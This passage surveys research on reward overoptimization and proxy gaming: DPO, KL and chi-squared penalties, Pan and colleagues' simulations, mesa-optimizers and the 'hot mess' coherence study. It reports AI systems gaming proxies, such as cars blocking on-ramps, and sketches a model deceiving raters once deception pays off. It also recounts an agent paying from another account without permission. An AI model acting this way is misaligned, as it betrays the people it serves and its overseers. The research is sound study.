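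### The same curve without a reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on people's choices between pairs of answers. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It uses the fact that, for the policy that best trades off reward against a KL penalty, the reward of an answer equals the weight of the penalty times ln[π(x)/π₀(x)], plus a constant that depends only on the question. So the policy contains an implicit reward model, in which an answer scores well if it has become much more likely than under the reference policy. Training raises that score for preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

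*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. The researchers trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven penalty weights. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat summaries written by people. The win rate generally rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With the weaker penalties, models tended to do best after a quarter of the training data and then get worse as they moved further from the reference policy.

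The reinforcement learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with about half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, which is the best-of-n formula apart from a constant, did about as well. The evidence supports a hump when performance is plotted against d, but it doesn't favour one formula over the other.

The hump also varied across models and methods. The smallest model reached much higher KL divergences under the same settings and began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline under IPO. Rafailov and colleagues also found that the length of an answer explained more of its implicit reward in weaker models, and when the penalty kept the model close to its reference policy. A model that has not moved far may therefore still rely heavily on a crude feature of the data, which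 is a problem for using distance as a measure of gaming.

### How much data a distance needs

If a proxy is only reliable where people have checked it, the safe distance from the reference policy should depend on how much they checked. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that more data improved gold scores, but they found no simple formula for the relationship. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and ln M, where K is the largest KL divergence allowed and M is the number of comparisons.

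Their model of the problem is very simple. There is a large stock of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given question with probability p. The reference policy chooses without knowing anything about the rewards, and the new policy can use the M comparisons. They prove that

gain over the reference policy ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

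The proof handles the two limits separately, starting with K. Under the reference policy, the reward of the chosen answer behaves like a draw from the normal distribution, in which very high values are very rare. By a standard inequality from information theory, a change of K nats can then raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive number t. Setting t to √(2K)/σ makes this bound as small as possible and gives a limit of σ√(2K).

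The limit from the data follows from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to any one question. The data contain no information about other answers, so on average those are no better than the reference policy's choice. At best, the policy can pick the best of the relevant answers, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a factor of about √2 of the combined limit when K and M are large.

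The data limit depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so extra data raises it only slightly. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the limit is about 4.2σ, and letting the policy move more than 8.7 nats from the reference policy cannot raise it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it to only about 4.7σ.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with 300 comparisons per question, so larger datasets had more questions. On 128 other questions, with 8,192 answers each, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N could reach. They repeated this with a second method, which gives each of the 8,192 answers a weight that rises exponentially with its proxy score.

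With error-free labels, √(ln M) explained between 97.0% and 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. With added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, it explained between 94.7% and 96.3%. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse, but ln M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Over this range of M, √(ln M) is nearly linear in ln M, so the two are hard to tell apart with ten datasets. The rewards of real answers were not quite normally distributed, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on the assumption of normality.

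The formula limits how much good optimization can do but not how much harm, so a policy that does terribly satisfies the inequality just as well as one that does nothing. In the part of the theory that shows the limit is nearly attainable, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each answer's true reward given the data. With such a proxy, the gains level off, but more optimization can never lower the expected true reward. Aouad and colleagues advise developers to let K grow in step with ln(pM) and warn that faster growth risks over-optimization, but the theorem implies only that faster growth is wasted. Because the experiment recorded peaks, the fit describes how high the gold score gets, not what happens to it afterwards.

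### Measures that count rare actions more heavily

The example of the deleted files suggests that KL divergence may simply be the wrong distance. It averages the logarithm of π(x)/π₀(x), and a logarithm grows slowly, so an output that has become a million times more likely adds little if it is still uncommon. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) · [π(x) / π₀(x)] − 1

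A stricter measure is the largest ratio across all outputs, which the quantilizer limits to 1/q. Researchers call such ratios measures of coverage because they become large when the reference policy hardly ever does what the new policy does.

The table applies all three to policies that share a reference policy, which takes a disastrous action with a probability of one in a million. That action has the highest proxy score. The last policy takes it 38% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy.

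| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Average ratio (χ² + 1) | Largest ratio | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 1/100 | 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Best of 100 | 3.6 | 50 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Disaster 38% of the time | 4.6 | 144,400 | 380,000 | 38% |

The first and last policies are equally far from the reference policy in KL divergence, but one is 3,800 times more likely to cause the disaster. Best-of-n offers the same protection as the quantilizer. It can only choose one of its n draws, so it can't make any answer more than n times as likely as under the reference policy.

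*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds a theory of reward hacking on the chi-squared divergence. It assumes only that the proxy and the true reward have some positive correlation r under the reference policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys as long as all the cars drive as humans do. When the researchers optimized for average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the motorway on-ramps, which sped up traffic already on the motorway but left the cars on the ramps stuck.

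They say that reward hacking has occurred when the optimized policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This test is stricter than checking whether true reward has fallen from its peak. In the invented table of gold scores, best-of-n at 16 nats scores below its peak but still above the reference policy, so it would not count as reward hacking.

Their main theorem guarantees that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

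where each gain is in standard deviations of the relevant reward under the reference policy. To see why, split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an error that has no correlation with it. The error has a variance of 1 − r² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy with a divergence of χ² can raise the average error by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Whatever proxy gain is left over must be real. No similar guarantee is possible from KL divergence and the correlation alone, since a rare enough error can be enormous without affecting the correlation much. (How much this matters depends on how common very large errors are, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, prove.)

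However, the guarantee covers only small amounts of optimization. Suppose a proxy has a high correlation of 0.8 with the true reward, and its scores are normally distributed. If optimization shifts the whole distribution of scores up by one standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least 0.27 standard deviations. If the shift is two standard deviations, the true reward could fall by as much as 3.0 under the theorem. Those shifts are only 0.5 and 2 nats of KL divergence. Gao and colleagues saw useful gains well beyond that distance, so the theorem's bound is far more conservative than real reward models seem to require.

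Laidlaw and colleagues also measure distance by comparing how often each policy encounters each situation. Developers usually compare the probabilities of individual actions, but small differences can accumulate over many steps, as they did for the quantilizer. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked very similar to the reference policy by this usual measure, yet it left patients with blood sugar far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

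In their experiments, any of these penalties was far better than none, but chi-squared had only a modest advantage over KL. With a language model, the reference policy had a true score of 16.4, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.2. Training with the KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and with the chi-squared penalty to 16.9, a difference smaller than the variation between runs with KL. Chi-squared did somewhat better in simulations of traffic and diabetes care, while KL did best in a simulation of pandemic policy. Penalizing situations instead of actions mattered more. In diabetes care, penalties on individual actions left the policy no better than the reference, while penalties on situations cut its losses by about a third with chi-squared and nearly as much with KL. These results use the best penalty weight in each case, which the researchers could identify because they had the true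 reward. A developer who has only the proxy would have to guess the weight.

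## The view that optimization power is an agent's capability

People who worry about stronger optimizers often mean more capable agents, with bigger networks, more training, finer control or better sensors, rather than rare outcomes or distance from a reference policy. Pan and colleagues built an influential experiment around this idea. They define optimization power as the effective search space of policies available to an agent, which depends on its model size, training steps, action space and observation space.

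On this definition, optimization power is what an agent could do, regardless of what it achieves. A larger network can represent more policies, and longer training can reach more of them. Finer actions allow manoeuvres that coarser ones don't, and better observations let an agent respond differently to situations that would otherwise look the same.

### Nine flawed proxies

Pan and colleagues used four simulations. In one, the policy drives some of the cars on a road network, among others that follow a model of human driving. In another, it tightens or relaxes social-distancing rules during a pandemic. The remaining two are the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies, and a model of a diabetic patient who needs insulin. (Laidlaw and colleagues later used all of these except the Atari game to test their penalties.)

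For each simulation, the researchers wrote down a true reward and one or more flawed proxies. They trained agents on the proxy alone and recorded both scores. Their main experiments varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell with more capability | Sharp transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
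| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Counts speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives too little weight to health | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Atari | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Atari | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
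| Diabetes | Counts health risk instead of the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at what Pan and colleagues call a phase transition, a capability threshold at which the agent's behavior changes qualitatively.

The clearest transition was in the blocked on-ramp case, which Laidlaw and colleagues later reproduced. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded the average speed of all the cars. Policies with small networks merged the self-driving cars onto the highway roughly as intended, which slowed other traffic slightly. Policies with networks above a certain size stopped the self-driving cars on the ramp and never merged. The highway cars greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down for merging cars, so the average speed rose even though the average commute got much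 longer.

Average speed can rise even as the average journey gets longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with a kilometre to go. If the ramp car merges, all 21 travel at 18 metres per second and arrive in about 56 seconds. If it stays where it is, the other 20 travel at 20 metres per second and arrive in 50 seconds, and the average speed, including the stationary car, rises to about 19 metres per second. But if the ramp car is still waiting when the simulation ends after 1,000 seconds, the average journey takes at least 95 seconds.

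Steinhardt (2023), in *Aligning Massive Models*, a talk that retells this case, points out that blocking the ramp is the policy that scores best on the proxy. The larger networks were better at the task the designers had set. The smaller ones served the designers' purpose because they failed to find the policy that scored best.

Such failures also happen with proxies that aren't obviously bad. The highway-merging proxy was the only one Pan and colleagues found to be negatively correlated with the true reward.

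The failures also vary widely in how much they resemble a step towards catastrophe. In the pandemic simulation, larger models imposed restrictions earlier, before clear signs of infection. That kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but it did political damage that the proxy didn't measure. In the diabetes simulation, larger models reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which made the treatment more expensive, and many patients would consider that an improvement overall.

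In a blog post, *emergent deception and emergent optimization*, Steinhardt suggests how a gradual increase in capability could change behaviour suddenly. Suppose human raters give a good honest answer 6 out of 7, and a deceptive answer 6.5 if they miss the deception and 1 if they catch it. If the deception succeeds with probability p, its expected rating is 6.5p + (1 − p), which exceeds 6 only when p is above about 91%. A model would therefore go from never trying to deceive the raters to always trying as its chance of fooling them rose from 90% to 92%. Steinhardt expects real changes to be less abrupt, since the chance of success varies from question to question. Tests on models below the threshold would still give little warning.

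In the other four cases, more capability did no harm. One Atari proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, which Pan and colleagues call a "pacifist run". The true reward was the ordinary game score, which a plane usually earns partly by destroying things, so this looks like a recipe for trouble. But larger models flew better, survived much longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. Their game scores went up although they fired less. (Some agents did exploit a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it was safe and had no need to shoot.)

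The type of flaw seems to have mattered. Four of the proxies gave too little weight to one of the right considerations, and the true reward fell with only one of them. The other five replaced a consideration, left one out, added one or measured something in only part of the road network, and the true reward fell with four of them. Nine proxies are too few to establish a rule, but the strength of the agents doesn't easily explain the pattern. Later accounts tend to omit this. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that more capable agents exploit flawed proxies more effectively, with a sharp drop in true reward at a threshold, and doesn't mention the proxies that led to no such drop.

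### Four settings without a common unit

Pan and colleagues varied model size, training steps, action space and observation space separately. These have no common scale, so nobody can say how many extra parameters are equivalent to one extra training step or a slightly better sensor. They varied the last three mainly to check the results for model size, and tested each in a single simulation.

As expected, when training continued on an Atari proxy that put too little weight on smooth flying, the true reward rose and then fell. Oddly, the table above shows no harm from a very similar Atari proxy. The two experiments didn't use exactly the same rewards, but they raise the possibility that one kind of "more optimization power" makes gaming worse where another doesn't.

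The researchers varied the action space by rounding the self-driving cars' accelerations to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the proxy score stayed roughly flat while the true reward fell. They varied what the agent could observe by randomly testing a larger or smaller share of the population in the pandemic simulation. With more testing, the proxy score again showed no clear change, and the true reward tended to fall.

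These two results are hard to fit on a single scale of optimization power. The agents did no better on the proxy, so Yudkowsky's bits, counted on the proxy against a fixed set of possible outcomes, would show no extra optimization. But the agents had more optimization power by Pan and colleagues' definition, and their true reward fell. One of the two measures must therefore leave out whatever caused the harm.

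For example, suppose that an agent with coarse control can carry out only one good policy, which scores 10 on the proxy and 8 on the true objective. Finer control adds another that also scores 10 on the proxy but only 3 on the true objective. Training on the proxy doesn't favor either policy, so if it produces each half the time, the average true score falls from 8 to 5.5 while the proxy score stays at 10. The agent has more options, but it is under no more pressure to score well on the proxy. If the new policy had a true score of 12 instead, the extra capability would have raised the average true score.

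Pan and colleagues would probably reply that all four settings increase what the agent can do, and that this is all they meant. In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, Steinhardt similarly treats an optimizer as stronger when it considers more policies and more varied ones. He argues that a richer set of policies is more likely to contain one that hacks the reward. In his example, a personal assistant optimizes its user's long-term success and well-being. With enough time and freedom of action, it could gradually persuade the user to adopt standards of success that are easier to meet.

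This reasonably explains why the four settings might all make gaming more likely, but it doesn't give them a common measure. Counting policies, the obvious candidate, wouldn't work because a harmless new policy adds as much to the count as a disastrous one. In the pandemic simulation, the agent can raise, lower or maintain the restrictions. If it can distinguish four situations, it has 3⁴ = 81 fixed rules to choose from, and if it can distinguish eight, it has 6,561, but the added rules might not include any exploits. The count also ignores training, which changes how well the agent searches its policies but not how many there are.

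In his talk, Steinhardt describes the evidence from Pan and colleagues and from Gao and colleagues together, saying that as optimization increases "by various metrics", the proxy score keeps rising while the true score rises and then falls. This description fits some of the experiments well, but not the ones with finer actions and better observations.

### Training compute as a common currency

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, at least has a single unit and combines model size with training time. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, give the usual approximation for language models:

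compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the words and fragments of words that the model processes. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the network makes a prediction, and in about four more when training works out how to adjust it. For agents in simulated worlds, Zheng and colleagues multiply the operations per frame by the number of frames, where a frame is one observation.

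Take again the large model with fifty updates against a reward model and the small one with 50,000. If they have 300 billion and 300 million parameters, and each update uses a million tokens, the costs are

large model: 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 9 × 10¹⁹ operations

small model: 6 × (3 × 10⁸) × (5 × 10¹⁰) = 9 × 10¹⁹ operations

By this measure, the two models are equally strong optimizers, although one has had a thousand times as many updates as the other. The tie also depends on leaving out pretraining. If the large model first learned from 6 trillion tokens of ordinary text, that took about 120,000 times as many operations as its training on the proxy. Which model is stronger depends on whether those operations count as optimization of the proxy, which is a matter of definition.

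Compute also doesn't reflect half of the settings that Pan and colleagues varied. Rounding a car's acceleration more finely, or testing more people for a virus, needn't increase the compute used in training. So compute could have been constant in the experiments where the proxy score stayed flat and the true reward fell.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, offer a more careful way to use compute. They define an agent's intrinsic performance as the least compute that would train a model of any size, from the same family, to reach the same score. Across several video games and a digit-recognition task, intrinsic performance I was related to model size N and the number of interactions with the environment E by approximately

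I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

where the other letters are constants that depend on the task. The equation says how much extra training can make up for a smaller model, which is the exchange rate that Pan and colleagues lacked. The table uses invented constants (α_N = α_E = 1, β = ½ and N_c = E_c = ½) and units in which compute is N × E.

| Model size | Interactions | Compute | Intrinsic performance |
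|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 392 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 392 |

All three runs use the same amount of compute, but the large model with little training and the small model with a lot of training waste most of it. A well-balanced run could match either of them with about 4% as much. Compute is therefore a fair measure of strength only when developers divide it sensibly between size and training. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found something similar for agents that learned Connect Four and Pentago with AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing against itself. Playing strength rose with compute when the agents were the optimal size, and with the number of parameters when compute wasn't the bottleneck.

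Intrinsic performance seems to be the best version of the idea, but it has two weaknesses as a scale for the continuum claim. It depends entirely on the score, so if the score is a proxy, the first and last rows of the table count as equally strong however different their true scores are. The exchange rate also changes from task to task. Hilton and colleagues estimate that, to make efficient use of compute, a model of a given size has to train about 2,000 times longer on the video game Dota 2 than on recognizing handwritten digits. They distrust the precise values of their constants but think this variation is too large to be an artefact.

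Even on one task, the ranking of two models given equal compute can reverse more than once as compute increases. Zheng and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller model on Craftax, a game of exploration and combat. The larger one did better with 10¹⁴ operations, worse with 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again with 10¹⁵. They suspect that the agents were giving up skill at fighting enemies for a more rewarding skill, finding the way into a dungeon. The smaller model could reuse its capacity for the new skill, and it saw more of the game for the same compute.

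### Later extensions

Declines also occur outside the four simulations. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that they occur with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of proxy and true rewards. But the paper varies how hard an agent pursues the proxy, not how capable the agent is, so it isn't a replication of the simulations.

The closest extension is Alexander Pan's own *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026), which studies language models from 2023 and 2024 that pursue a goal over several rounds of feedback without further training. In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote tweets about 100 news stories. After each round, another model judged whether the new tweet was more engaging than the previous one, and GPT-4 then tried to improve on the winner. Over about ten rounds, the tweets became more engaging and more toxic, though the average toxicity score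 stayed at around 0.1 or less out of 1. Larger models in the Claude 3 family wrote tweets that were more engaging and more toxic than those of smaller ones. In another experiment, agents performed everyday tasks with simulated software that sometimes returned errors, and their violations of unstated constraints tended to get more severe as the errors accumulated. One agent that had too little money in an account to pay someone looked for other accounts and paid from one of them without permission.

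Pan's definition of optimization has changed since 2022. A run now exhibits optimization if its proxy score is higher at the end than at the start, so the definition measures outcomes. By that standard, finer steering and wider testing added no optimization in the earlier experiments. The 2022 definition, in turn, doesn't capture the optimization in the tweet experiment, because GPT-4 had the same parameters, training and available actions in the last round as in the first, and only the feedback it was given had changed.

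## The view that there are different kinds of optimization

Training optimized GPT-4, and in the tweet experiment GPT-4 then optimized its tweets. Some AI safety researchers think these two processes are different things, even though both are called optimization. If they are right, a better unit won't fix the continuum claim, because there is no single quantity to measure.

A chess program illustrates the differences. Suppose a developer trains a neural network that takes a position, gives each legal move a probability and scores the position as a whole. The program can run the network once and play the most probable move. Or, with the same parameters, it can add a tree search, which works through its possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own answers to those, uses the network to score the positions it reaches, and plays the move with the best prospects.

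Suppose also that the developer rewarded the network for the value of the pieces it captured, although the true objective was to win. If the program could give checkmate while the opponent still had five other pieces, it would score higher on the proxy by capturing those pieces instead.

### Comparing candidates and steering one course

Yudkowsky's bits measure how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argues that the kind of space differs between processes, and that people make mistakes when they treat these processes as the same.

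A selection process can try many candidates, get feedback on each one and discard all but the best. Training algorithms and natural selection work this way. A control process gets only one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to correct its course as it flies, and each correction affects what it can do next.

Bits are a better measure of selection than of control. If the tree search picks the top-scoring move out of 32, it has exerted 5 bits, and anyone can check this because the program scored all 32. The missile flew only once, so its bits depend on what we assume would have happened otherwise. For example, a missile that flew straight would have had a different chance of hitting than one that steered at random. The missile also might not contain any representation of its goal, so an observer may have to infer that too.

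The chess program does both selection and control. A real game is a control problem because the program can't take its moves back, but on each turn the search selects among moves in a model of the game. The program can be good at selection and still be bad at control. If a programming error made the search treat bishops as rooks, it could compare a million lines of play, pick the best one in its model, and lose. Demski would measure its power as a selector by the options it picks within the model, and as a controller by what happens on the real board.

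He doesn't claim to have found a sharp boundary, and his point about baselines doesn't depend on one. He considers whether selection is optimization in which only the end result matters, but natural selection doesn't fit, since every step of it seems to count. He also wonders whether the two words describe ways of analysing a system rather than types of system, and admits that he is probably still confused.

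### Searching for an answer and having learned one

Beren Millidge distinguishes direct from amortized optimization. A direct optimizer works out a response to each situation it faces, as the tree search does. An amortized optimizer applies a learned mapping from situations to good responses, as the network does when it plays without search.

The term comes from spreading a cost over many uses. As an invented example, suppose training takes 10²⁰ operations and running the network once takes 10⁹. Spread over 10¹¹ moves, training adds only another 10⁹ operations per move. A search that runs the network on 10,000 positions takes 10¹³ operations for every move, however many games the program has played.

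The two also respond differently to extra resources. The tree search can use another hour to look further ahead, but the network on its own answers after one pass, so extra time doesn't change its answer. Its behavior in an unfamiliar position depends on how well its training generalizes.

This suggests amortized systems should be safer. The network on its own will tend to repeat the kinds of capture that earned reward in training, while the search may find new ways to capture pieces. But the argument is weaker if training explores widely. Over many millions of games, training may have covered most of the ways to exploit the proxy, and the network will have learned the ones that earned reward.

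The experiments by Gao and colleagues used both kinds. Best-of-n is direct optimization, because it compares candidates from scratch for each question, while reinforcement learning is amortized. This difference may be part of why KL divergence couldn't be used to compare them.

Many systems mix direct and amortized optimization. The chess program's search uses a learned network to score positions, and a language model that reasons at length produces each word from a learned mapping but may use the words to compare options. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of Millidge's idea, suggests treating the two as ends of a spectrum. That is more realistic, but this spectrum is not the scale in the continuum claim, because a system can move along it without getting any better at achieving its objective.

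### Optimizers that training produces

A programmer wrote the chess program's search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens if training produces a network that has learned to search by itself.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. In machine learning, the training algorithm is the base optimizer, and if the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is called a mesa-optimizer. Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation" remarks that this sounds almost exactly like a direct optimizer. The two terms differ,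 though, because a hand-written tree search is a direct optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer, since no training process produced it.

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why training might favour learned search. Suppose the base optimizer can exert P bits in total and the network will face N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building a network that can exert x bits of its own in any situation uses up f(x) of the base optimizer's bits, and the rest go into tuning, spread evenly across the situations. Each situation then receives

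(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. The table uses invented values, with P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x², and shows the x that makes this total as large as possible.

| Situations | Best x (bits from the network) | Bits from training | Total | Total with no learned search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Learned search adds almost nothing when there are few situations, and doubles the total when there are many. This fits the paper's examples. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, whereas the best chess and Go programs in 2019 searched during play. The model probably overstates the advantage of search, since chess positions have a lot in common and a network can apply what it learned from one to another. Hubinger and colleagues call many of the model's assumptions questionable.

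They also expect larger networks to be more likely to contain a learned optimizer, because a larger network can represent more algorithms. If so, adding parameters could change what kind of optimizer a network is, which makes it harder to treat model size as a simple measure of strength.

A learned optimizer might also pursue the wrong objective. In one of their examples, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things. If the doors are later blue and the maze contains other red objects, an agent that seeks red things will go to those, and a better planner will get there faster. This failure wouldn't be specification gaming, because the agent earns less reward than it should. A stronger optimizer would score worse on both the proxy and the true objective.

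### Whether trained systems pursue reward

Researchers often describe reinforcement learning as producing agents that try to maximize reward. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, argues that such agents generally do not optimize for reward. The writer Gwern disagrees with him, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question another forum user posted in response to Turner. Gwern holds that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

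Turner's argument starts from the observation that reward in training reinforces whatever led to it. When the chess network captures an undefended knight, training strengthens the computations it used to spot the knight and choose the capture. The result could be a network that is very good at spotting undefended pieces and has no representation of reward.

Suppose the program could also press a key that adds 100 points to its reward counter. A network that has only learned to capture pieces would have no tendency to press it. A tree search that scores each option by predicting the counter would press it if the key were among the options it considered. Turner's argument fits the network without search, and Gwern's position fits this kind of search. Language models are harder to place because they have already learned what reward is in pretraining, and reinforcement learning could strengthen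 their reasoning about it.

An agent can still game a proxy without wanting reward. The chess network that ignores checkmate to capture pieces is gaming its proxy whether or not it represents the reward internally. Turner's argument is more relevant to whether a system would tamper with its own reward.

### Which optimizer is the strong one

Together, these distinctions show why "a stronger optimizer" is ambiguous:

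1. Training acts on parameters. It favours versions of the network that score well on the proxy.
2. When training ends, the parameters stop changing. Whatever the program then achieves comes from the computation it runs during the game.
3. That computation may involve a great deal of search or none, and it may be aimed at the proxy, at something that went along with the proxy in training, or at nothing in particular.
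4. So the strength of the optimization that produced a network doesn't determine the strength of the optimization that the network carries out.

Suppose one chess program uses a network trained for a long time and plays without search, while another uses a briefly trained network and searches 10,000 positions per move. They might win equally often but would find flaws in the proxy at different times. The first program's exploits are found during training, so its developer has a chance to see them in the training games. The second program may first find an exploit during a real match.

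The continuum claim runs from the robot arm to a future superhuman AI. In the usual account, training found the trick of flipping the Lego block, and the arm only carries it out. The superhuman AI finds its own exploits as it plans. The continuum therefore runs from a strong training process to a strong planner, and anyone making the claim needs a reason to think that strengthening training leads to a strong planner. Hubinger and colleagues offer one, but it is a hypothesis about how search arises, and it doesn't follow from greater strength alone.

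Someone who favours a single scale can reply that only outcomes matter. If random play would beat a certain opponent about once in a million (2²⁰) games, a program that always beats that opponent exerts 20 bits, whether it searches for good moves or has memorised them. Demski accepts that plants achieve complicated goals without apparent search, and that a system with no internal search could still be severely misaligned. Hubinger and colleagues even add the bits from training to the bits from the network in their formula, as if the two were interchangeable.

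This reply is right about harm but less useful for prediction. Suppose the games start from unusual positions where a random player's chances are the same as before, and the searching program still always wins while the searchless one wins half its games. If a failure to win counts as zero, the searching program still averages 20 bits, but the searchless one now averages 10. Their equal scores in ordinary games did not reflect this difference, and the continuum claim is a prediction about situations that nobody has tried yet. How extra search affects the gaming of proxies in practice is a separate, experimental question.

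### Whether more capable models are more coherent

The planner that people fear pursues one goal consistently through a long series of actions. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, proposed in 2023 that more intelligent entities are less coherent, or more of a "hot mess". According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he treats effective capability as roughly total capability multiplied by the fraction applied coherently. A model with twice the capability and half the coherence of another would be no better at pursuing its objective.

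Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a group that includes Sohl-Dickstein, tested the idea by running models repeatedly on the same tasks. They split the error into bias, which is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from run to run:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. The table shows a squared-error version of this ratio for four invented models answering a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is A.

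| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A half the time, otherwise B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| A 70% of the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.8 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The experiments used reasoning models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs that had to pass unit tests, and questions about AI safety. Each model normally ran at least 30 times per question.

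Failures became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different runs on the same question. The longer runs were markedly more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced it.

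Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every difficulty level. On easy general knowledge questions, their remaining errors also became more consistent. On the hardest ones, incoherence stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy.

Another experiment is closely related to the distinction between direct and amortized optimization. The researchers wrote an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface, then trained networks of different sizes to imitate its steps. Larger networks had much less bias but only somewhat less variance, so as size increased, the networks seemed to learn the right target faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

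The measure has drawn heavy criticism. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that it is only a ratio, so a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost entirely incoherent, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent. He also complains that the paper basically assumes away deceptive schemers, since a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do harm would leave no errors to analyse. Sohl-Dickstein replied that we would be much better off with the nearly error-free model in the example, and that he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligent systems.

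Variance can fall while making up a larger share of a model's error. Between the second and fourth rows of the table, it falls by nearly two-thirds, but its share of the error rises from 50% to 90%. Models could therefore be losing coherence by that measure while doing better on a benchmark, from the evaluation group METR, that rewards staying coherent for longer. One reader of RobertM's post doubted this because the industry is competing to do well on that benchmark.

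The fourth row also shows why error-incoherence is a poor measure of gaming. If B is an exploit, the model games the proxy in one run out of ten, always in the same way, yet its error-incoherence is 90%. More generally, when a model's only wrong answer to a question is B, its error-incoherence is one minus its error rate, so the model looks less coherent as the exploit becomes rarer.

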